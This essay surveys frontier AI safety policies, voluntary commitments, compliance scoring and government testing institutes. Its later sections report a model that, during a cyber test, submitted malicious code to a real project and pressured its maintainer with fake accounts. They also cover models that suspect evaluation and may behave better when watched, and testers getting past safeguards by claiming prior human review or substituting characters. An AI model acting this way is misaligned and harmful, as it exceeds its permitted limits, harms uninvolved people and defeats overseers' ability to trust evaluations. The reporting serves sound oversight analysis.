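Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safeguards. It will then wait until its own are at least as good. Anthropic will also try to match any competitor's better safeguard that it could adopt at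 similar cost, though not necessarily by delaying. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

In the second part of his review, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic made no promise about what it would do if a close competitor had worse safeguards, which he considers the most likely situation. He presumes that it would go ahead. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started from strong safeguards and let the company weaken them if rivals were reckless, while the new one starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them only if rivals strengthen theirs or Anthropic is well ahead.

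Two new kinds of document partly fill the gap. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls public but not "hard commitments", such as keeping central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for signs of trouble. By 2 April, Anthropic (2026) had marked two modest goals as complete: one to start some ambitious security projects and one to write an internal report on data retention.

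The Risk Reports are more substantial. Every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the danger from its models, including any used only inside the company that pose significantly greater risks than its public ones. It must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and admit when a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally dangerous. If a decision to proceed depends heavily on that comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Williams and Freund know of no other frontier lab that explains such decisions in a structured way. But Anthropic still mostly assesses itself, and a bad report doesn't block anything. Mowshowitz regards the lack of any requirement to be met before release as the policy's most important omission.

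### The threshold for AI that does AI research

Anthropic has rewritten this threshold more than any other. It may also be the most important one, because it is meant to detect the start of recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable AI models. Both promises to delay and the automatic requirement for outside review now depend on it.

Under version 2.2, a model reached the lower threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company would then need ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of the threshold, but added that confidently ruling out that a model had reached it was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Anthropic abolished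 the threshold two weeks later.

The timing looks bad, but the threshold would have required little extra work from Anthropic, which had already decided to publish a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same material. The higher thresholds would have required much more. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching them within two years. He saw no plausible way to meet the security requirements by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it about as much. So Anthropic had not yet been forced to pause when it dropped its promise, but it could foresee having to.

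Anthropic then clarified the remaining threshold twice. In April, it explained that doubled progress meant progress in AI's capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4, gives a worked example. If developers use three times as much computing power in a normal year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, the combined gain is 9-fold. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so a doubled rate means an 81-fold gain in one year.

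In July Anthropic added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress stayed constant or slowed, even if it would have been far slower without AI. The company reasoned that AI might only be making up for a slowdown elsewhere, in which case the trend could well continue instead of accelerating. That is a sensible way to define runaway progress, but it also means that AI could take over a large share of research without triggering this part of the test. The alternative test is whether models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It might catch that case, but only very late.

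The other revisions since February were mixed. Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust power to approve outside reviewers and to request reviews. It also entitled fewer employees to see an unredacted Risk Report, because the company had grown and some of the material was sensitive. In May it rewrote the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace one of the few hundred or so specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

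### The other companies' frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. Staff were to rate each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, persuasion, and autonomy. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would continue developing it only if it rated high or lower.

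In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework around two capability levels, high and critical. It could release a model with high capability if safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model with critical capability would also need safeguards during development. The company began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category and moved persuasion from the framework to its ordinary usage rules.

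The 2025 version also let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

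Anthropic had adopted a looser clause six months earlier. It applied if a rival was about to pass a threshold, whereas OpenAI's applied only if a rival had actually released a model. Both clauses share a weakness, because once one dangerous model is on the market, a second adds less risk, and each company can truthfully argue that its own contribution is small. If several companies reason this way in turn, they will all end up with the standard of the least careful one.

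Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, defines "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological threats, cyberattacks and AI research. If a model approached one before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause its release or development, or take other steps such as more precise testing. Because it allowed those other steps, the promise was weaker than Anthropic's from the start. In February 2025 the company added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. It also said that one company's security measures are worth much less if the rest of the field doesn't adopt them. A third version, in September 2025, covered harmful manipulation and models that might interfere with people's ability to direct them or shut them down.

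Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. In it, Meta promises outright to stop developing a model that reaches critical risk. But a model reaches that level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a capability that people can already get from other tools may not count. Meta therefore put the comparison with rivals in the threshold itself instead of in a separate exception.

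xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and a fuller Risk Management Framework that August, with unusually precise numbers. Its models should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and give dishonest answers less than half the time on a test called MASK. Outsiders can check such figures, which is more than they can do with a "strong argument". But the figures describe how a model behaves with its safeguards on. They don't oblige xAI to adopt stricter safeguards as its models become more capable, and being honest slightly more than half the time is a low standard.

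### The dispute over version 3.0

Anthropic argued that it had designed the old policy for political conditions that never developed. It had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but the evidence was too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the later safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND judges that defending against the most capable states' top-priority operations is not currently possible. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, but it thought this would go against the policy's purpose.

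Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it with more enthusiasm. He said that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of RSPs. In his view, the old policy had led Anthropic to build defences against jailbreaks that it would not otherwise have built, because the target was hard but reachable and gave many teams a reason to cooperate. The goals for ASL-4, he said, were so remote that the urgency disappeared. He also thought that a company facing a ruinous pause would always be under pressure to conclude that its models were below the threshold or its safeguards good enough. He argued that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals, though he could imagine circumstances in which it would be right.

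The point about pressure is the best argument for the change, and Williams and Freund largely accept it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could pause and fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the pledge openly, which they preferred. They first reacted negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive after studying it more closely, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without adopting the new reports. They also think that a company that blames a collective action problem should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

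Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public reporting. But he told TIME that without fixed thresholds the danger might rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Losing fixed thresholds is a real setback, even if the old ones were blurred, because with a threshold someone at least has to decide, on a particular day, whether a model has crossed it.

Some of Anthropic's sharpest critics agree with its decision to drop the old Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Oliver Habryka called the old RSP unworkable and thought abandoning it was right. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting, before it had to break its promises, that it would not keep them. But they object to what people at Anthropic had led others to believe.

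Habryka says employees told him that Anthropic aimed to withstand state-backed hackers and was ready to pause if it couldn't. He thinks such assurances made it socially acceptable to work at Anthropic and quietened people who would otherwise have opposed it. He exempts Karnofsky, whose statements to him had been consistent. Hubinger, whom Habryka quotes as an example, answered that he had always presented responsible scaling policies (RSPs) as a route to regulation. He agreed that people should expect less of them now that regulation looked very unlikely. Habryka replied that what turned out to matter was whether Anthropic's leaders still thought a pause was a good idea, a condition the policy had never listed.

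Other evidence supports much of Habryka's account. Thomas, who favours version 3.0, wrote that many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement, including on his own part, and an employee has little to gain from such an admission. Karnofsky also accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

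The harm done by the false impression is harder to gauge. Karnofsky had heard many claims that people made important decisions because of the pledge, but few specifics about who had promised what to whom. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes one example from Ruben Bloom. Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he could worry less because the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When that assurance lapsed, the RSP replaced it as the reason to trust the company.

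### Whether a promise its maker may revise is a commitment

Normally, only the person who receives a promise can release the maker from it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) was never a promise in that sense, because the company can change it without any outsider's agreement. Under the current rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company may publish a new version on the day it takes effect. Strictly speaking, then, Anthropic commits either to follow the policy or to announce a different one by the time it stops following it.

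That still has value, because it rules out secret departures from the policy. One Anthropic employee defended version 3.0 on this basis, arguing that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. He said violations would include knowingly misleading readers of a Risk Report, or proceeding without the approval of the board and the trust because rivals are worse. A critic replied that most people had understood the original pledge as "we won't do this", without the addition "unless we publicly change our mind first". Anthropic followed its procedure for changing the policy, but it also disappointed an expectation that its own staff had encouraged.

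A revisable policy can still bind a company if revising it is difficult or damaging enough. Karnofsky objects to the idea that Anthropic can rewrite the RSP at any time, since this rewrite took about a year of hard work. It also brought headlines about a broken pledge and lost the company some trust. But Anthropic evidently expected that complying with the old policy would be worse. It kept its ASL-3 commitments, whose burden it could bear, and revised the ASL-4 ones, whose burden it believed it could not. This fits the weak form of the absorption prediction well, but the strong form less well, because Karnofsky describes the ASL-3 work as a real burden on many teams, and the company has kept those protections.

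Anthropic could have made the promise firmer without making it permanent. It could have required the trust's consent before loosening the policy, or a delay of several months before a looser version took effect, so that employees, investors and governments had time to respond. Williams and Freund suggest smaller steps, such as guaranteed minimum spending on the roadmap's goals. Habryka advises companies to stop using the word "committed" for things they only intend to do.

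A framework is also only a statement of intent, and a company's conduct can be better or worse than what it wrote. Karnofsky concedes that the new text does little to ensure that a company's Risk Reports are good. Anthropic lowered none of its existing safeguards when it withdrew the pledge, and its training freeze of April 2026 came less than three months later.

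## Whether the companies kept their promises

Between July 2023 and July 2024, sixteen companies made the same eight promises to the Biden White House. Among other things, they agreed to red-team their models (attack them to find flaws), protect their model weights, and report publicly on what their models could do. The promises were meant to last until laws covered the same issues. There was no penalty for breaking them, and the White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

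### The White House commitments

A later academic study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. One indicator was whether a company limits access to its model weights to people whose jobs require it. Using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, making 480 judgements each. They agreed on 363 of the 480 and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

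On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI came first with 25 out of 30 (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%.

| Commitment | Average of 16 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking of audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
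| Research on risks to society | 55% | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Information sharing | 53% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

The best result, for watermarking, is partly due to the scoring method. Many companies got full marks because they make no audio or images and so had nothing to mark. The eight that do make them still averaged 84%. The worst result, for weight security, has two values because the paper gives the data company Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. With either score, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point.

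This list is close to a proper test of the weak form of the absorption prediction, because the White House wrote it before anyone knew the outcomes. Some of the results fit the prediction. All sixteen companies reported their models' capabilities, which they would want to do anyway to sell the models, and all had joined some forum for sharing information. The companies scored badly on red-teaming and weight security, which both take skilled staff and money.

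Other results don't fit the idea that companies kept the cheap commitments and neglected the expensive ones. Helping with society's greatest challenges is good publicity, and a company can choose how much to spend on it, yet companies scored no better on it, on average, than on red-teaming. OpenAI and Anthropic met every red-teaming indicator. Weight security is also a poor test of willingness to pay, because companies have their own reasons to protect valuable property and good reasons not to disclose how they do it. Nobody has estimated what each commitment costs, so any sorting into cheap and expensive is a guess.

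### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments obtained another set of promises at a summit in Seoul, again from sixteen companies. Nine had already signed the White House list. The other seven were xAI, Mistral of France, Zhipu AI of China (now called Z.ai), Naver and Samsung of South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. As *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) points out, they also agreed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their own thresholds.

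When the deadline came, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, judged that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one part of the promise. It gave six companies an F, and its highest grade was a B- for Anthropic.

The record looks better if we only count documents. By March 2025, four more companies had signed, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted published frameworks from twelve of the twenty signatories. The twelve included all five frontier labs, though xAI had issued only a draft. In December 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed the same twelve. Of the other eight, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six had published nothing of the kind. One of the six was MiniMax, among the Chinese companies whose late signing MLex (2025) reported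 three days before the Paris summit. Mistral and Z.ai still had no framework in the summer of 2026, two years after signing.

So the companies that broke the promise to publish were mostly not the ones at the frontier. It is harder to judge how much the frontier labs had promised. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic got 34%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. These scores are low, though the standard was deliberately demanding and the field had only a few years' practice. Inexperience doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 54%.

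### The AI Safety Index

Tegmark's Future of Life Institute grades companies on a wider range of conduct. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains, from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They graded against an absolute standard and could weight the indicators as they liked. Each company's overall grade is the average of its six domain grades.

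The table compares grades from the fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, with those from December 2025 and from the first edition in late 2024. The first-edition grades come from *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post quoting IEEE Spectrum, which gives exact grades only for the top and bottom companies.

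| Company | Late 2024 | December 2025 | July 2026 | Score out of 4.3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | F | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D+ or lower | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | D | F | 0.47 |
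| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

The three leading labs and Meta have better grades than in 2024, but much of that gain came before December 2025. Since then, four companies' grades have fallen and only Meta's has risen. Small changes mean little, since OpenAI got a C rather than a C+ because of 0.02 points. The institute also added two indicators for 2026, on serious incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel. xAI's grade may have fallen partly because, for the first time since the Index began, it did not answer the institute's survey.

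All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade, a D+. The panel also criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or dropping promises to pause.

The institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so it isn't a neutral examiner. Two of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain are whether a company has endorsed the 2025 statement calling for that prohibition and whether it answered the institute's own survey. These indicators can't explain a D+ on existential safety, which is a separate domain, but a reader who thinks superintelligence is worth building has some reason to discount the overall grades.

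### OpenAI's computing pledge

Most of the promises so far are hard to check because they contain no numbers. One well-known exception came in July 2023, when OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The company promised the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that it never got the promised computing power. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its total allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI had already closed the team by the time of the report, less than a year into the planned four years. The company did not immediately reply to Quartz's request for comment.

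The promise was ambiguous even though it included a number. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in July 2023 and 200 by the following spring (both figures are invented). If the promise meant a fifth of the original machines for all four years, the team should have had 20 units that spring, or 10% of the new total. If it meant a fixed amount of computation spread evenly over the four years, the team should have had 5 units, or 2.5%. Some readers at the time took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI would own during those years, which would have been 40 units that spring.

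daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a second-hand summary of a New Yorker investigation, puts the team's actual share at 1–2%. In the example, that would be far below the first and third readings but only a little below the second. OpenAI could also have argued that it had until 2027 to deliver.

That argument would be easier to accept if the company had granted the team's requests or kept the team. Fortune's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing what it had spent. On the available evidence, OpenAI broke a promise that would have been expensive to keep. This supports the weak form of the absorption prediction, and it is better evidence than any of the average scores because computing power used for safety research can't also be used to build products.

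### Safety reports that came late

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a model card, a document that describes the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that documentation would come with the general release.

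Google had promised the White House that it would report on its new models, including the safety tests it had run. The promise made no exception for experimental releases, but it set no deadline for the reports, so Google could say it had kept its word even though people were already using the model without being able to read about its risks. The delay was short and nothing suggests that the model was dangerous, but a report published after a release comes too late to help anyone outside the company object to that release.

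xAI's case is worse. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 with no model card, although, as Stelling and colleagues point out, its framework committed it to sharing the results of its evaluations. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, responded that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. It published no results until a model card appeared in August.

That same month xAI replaced its draft framework with a final version that left out the draft's specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Grok 4's results on cyberattack tests were above those thresholds. xAI was entitled to change a document it had called a draft, and the removal doesn't prove that Grok 4's results were the reason. But because of the change, xAI didn't have to explain what it would do about a model that had exceeded its own thresholds.

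### What scorers can't see

Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they couldn't find public evidence, so a company that protected its model weights very well but didn't disclose it would get the same score as one that left them unprotected. The companies hadn't promised to publish proof, except under the commitment on public reporting. The researchers still thought it fair to judge public promises by public evidence, and they suggested that future commitments require companies to report what they have done. Anthropic already keeps a web page that lists its promises alongside what it thinks it has done to meet them, which is useful to outside reviewers but doesn't replace an independent check.

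A study can also give a company credit for a promise it broke. OpenAI ranked first in the White House study and got credit for advancing safety research, even though Fortune had reported its broken computing pledge seven months before the cut-off. The study excluded press reports to treat all companies alike, so it couldn't count Fortune's report. The Future of Life Institute does use press reports and surveys, but it has to assume that what companies report officially is true. The 2026 edition of its index lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented, based on Anthropic's own survey response.

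A company can also disclose a great deal and still be unsafe. Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process works. A company could score well even if its thresholds are too high to catch anything or its auditors don't know what to look for.

Vague promises are a different problem because a company can keep them without changing much. The White House text included a promise to protect children. Meta got credit for keeping it because it worked with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. A stricter scorer could have failed Meta, and neither decision would have been clearly wrong. Wang and colleagues doubted whether commitments this broad mean anything.

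*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) describes a remedy that finance already uses. Before a review, the company or an outside firm turns each promise into specific controls, and the reviewer then checks whether people follow them. This would make it much easier to show that a company had broken a promise, so companies may need persuading to agree.

### What the differences between companies suggest

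Some companies do consistently better than others. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Anthropic and OpenAI took the top two places in all three assessments, which were that study, the grading of frameworks and the latest Index. The assessments share some evidence, so their results aren't independent, but they used different methods and scorers.

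This is evidence against the view that competition leaves companies no choice. Anthropic and xAI sell similar products in the same market, but Anthropic publishes far more about its safety work. The labs that hired the most safety advocates also tend to score highest, which fits what reformists hoped for.

There are other explanations, though. People who care about safety may choose companies that already take it seriously. Large companies have more staff to write reports. The scorers may also favour Anthropic's approach, because its policy was the model for many later frameworks. Wang and colleagues themselves suspected that the earliest signatories scored well because the promises suited what they were already doing. If so, a high score shows that a company kept its promise, but not that the promise changed its behaviour.

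The ranking below the top also depends on what scorers count. Stelling and colleagues put Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contained firmer commitments. AI Lab Watch, another tracker that looks at conduct more broadly, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

A leader's stated fears about AI are a poor guide to the company's record. Elon Musk called AI humanity's biggest existential threat in 2014, but xAI, which he runs, got an F in 2026. Z.ai's chief executive signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, but his company still hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

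A company can rank first in the Index without raising its standards. Anthropic ranked first in July 2026, five months after it withdrew its pledge to pause, and the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse that decision.

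## What became of the testing agreements with government institutes

Government testers can examine a model before its release if the lab lets them, unlike outsiders who grade the labs on public evidence. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies and a group of governments reached a voluntary understanding that governments would help test new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each announced an institute to do the testing.

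The understanding was general, with no deadlines or penalties. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading labs had still not let the British institute test a model before release. The institute may have caused some of the delay itself, since it was only months old and had to hire testers and build secure systems.

Agreements with individual companies worked better. OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in August 2024. According to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, the American and British institutes then ran their first joint test, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and published the results. They did the same for OpenAI's o1 that December.

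### New names and a new mission

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the US institute began to expect changes. Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that officials were considering the new name in late May. A draft press release gave the body largely the duties it already had. But on 3 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Lutnick complained of regulation under the guise of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards."

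The centre kept testing, though. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) said it would pay more attention to the potential of commercial AI while still evaluating safety and vulnerabilities. MacKenzie reported in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the news, seeing the old mission under a new name.

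That was only partly right. By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for all AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the centre, sets out its mission in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Staff are to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." They must also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

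The list of risks omits loss of control over AI, though the words "such as" leave room for it. The centre's research blog has also covered a related problem, AI agents that cheat on evaluations. But people who fear a misaligned superintelligence think the danger may be impossible to demonstrate until it is too late, so a focus on demonstrable risks is poorly suited to their concern.

Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, but its staff went on studying loss of control. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says it is a research priority to find out whether other AI systems and human overseers can catch a misbehaving model.

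### From two American agreements to five

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* doesn't list the terms that changed.

The timing probably helped. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities. The day before the new agreements, the New York Times reported that the White House was considering compulsory review of new models, and SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) named Mythos as the catalyst. Companies that expected a compulsory system had good reason to join a voluntary one first. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier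 AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called the agreements a sharp change for an administration that had favoured fast innovation without guardrails.

### What a lab hands over and what it keeps

A test starts when the company gives government staff access to a model. The agreements cover both unreleased models and models already on sale. CAISI reported in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. The total doesn't separate the two groups, so outsiders can't tell how many tests came early enough to affect a release.

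Developers often give testers a version of the model with some or all of its safeguards removed. If a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers learn little about what information it could give someone who later gets around the refusal. The safeguards need a separate test. In earlier work with Anthropic, the centre's testers got past them by claiming that a human had already reviewed a request, or by substituting characters in the text. SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

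NIST announced no minimum period for testing, so a company could give testers access either a few days or two months before a launch and still fit the public description of the agreements. The difference matters because testers need time to build tasks suited to a new model, and the company needs time to fix the problems they find.

The results go first to the government and the company. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and some testing can be classified. The public learns much less. Since its 2025 renaming, CAISI has published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek's and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it then stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August 2026. Some secrecy is sensible, because a full account of how a model helped design a weapon would help other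 people design one, but that can't justify withholding every summary of how American models performed.

Finally, the company decides how to respond to the test results. NIST presents the agreements as a way to drive "voluntary product improvements", and CAISI can't delay a release, however bad the results. ABC News compares this with car safety, where federal officials crash cars into walls, publish the data and set standards that manufacturers have to meet. CAISI tests models but sets no binding standards, and lately it hasn't published the data either.

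The centre is also weak as an organisation. It has no permanent basis in law. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets. That is the same as its initial budget in 2024, when it had agreements with only two companies. In April 2026 it hired Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares for the job, then lost it after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months, and in November the centre had only an acting director.

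### What the British tests found

UK AISI has published much more about American models than CAISI has. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of tests. In capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a protected piece of data. In longer simulations, called cyber ranges, it has to carry out an attack with many steps.

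The institute had two such ranges. In May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). No model had completed the second range before.

Three successes in ten attempts give only a rough idea of how often a model succeeds, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can keep trying. If the true rate were 30% and the attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The first complete success therefore matters more to a defender than the exact success rate, and the institute made it public about five weeks after Anthropic announced the model.

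In a July 2026 test, UK AISI asked a later model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. The model had internet access, which was then the institute's normal practice, and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The test was not designed to look for such actions.

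In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI (2026) judged that this caused no real-world harm but was a serious incident. The institute published a report on 4 August, changed how it isolates and monitors models under test, and stopped giving them internet access by default. In October, the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis of why the model had ignored its limits.

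The incident is embarrassing for the institute, whose test exposed outsiders to an attack. It is also some of the best evidence that government testing can produce information the public wouldn't otherwise have. The transcripts showed that Mythos 5 would sometimes attack people who had nothing to do with its task, which a high score for hacking ability would not have revealed.

Such tests are getting harder to interpret because models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026, UK AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that behaves well only when it thinks it is being tested could easily pass such an evaluation.

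Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 was 43%, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1, but it measures something different. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal states, and counted the transcripts in which a belief that it was in a test seemed to influence a concrete choice. A model can consider the possibility without acting on it, so the two measures are compatible. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum post that quotes Anthropic's numbers, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how much the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

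That missing estimate matters a great deal. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't (both rates are invented). If it suspects a test 96% of the time in the laboratory, testers will see it misbehave in about 1.4% of tasks (0.96 × 1% + 0.04 × 10%). If it suspects one only 10% of the time in ordinary use, it will misbehave in 9.1% of tasks there (0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10%), so the test would understate the problem more than sixfold. If the model behaves the same either way, the test is accurate even if the model suspects it 96% of the time. Testers can't tell these cases apart just by measuring how often a model suspects a test.

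Tests of what a model can do are less exposed to this problem, since a model can't fake a skill it lacks, though it could hide one it has. Government testing is therefore currently more reliable for assessing the risk of misuse than the risk of loss of control.

### The White House plan to vet new models

In June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a separate, voluntary review process for models with strong cyber capabilities. In May, newspapers had expected the review to be compulsory. The order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

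The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, has the central role. Security officials build a classified set of tests, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government then asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", which include companies that run critical infrastructure.

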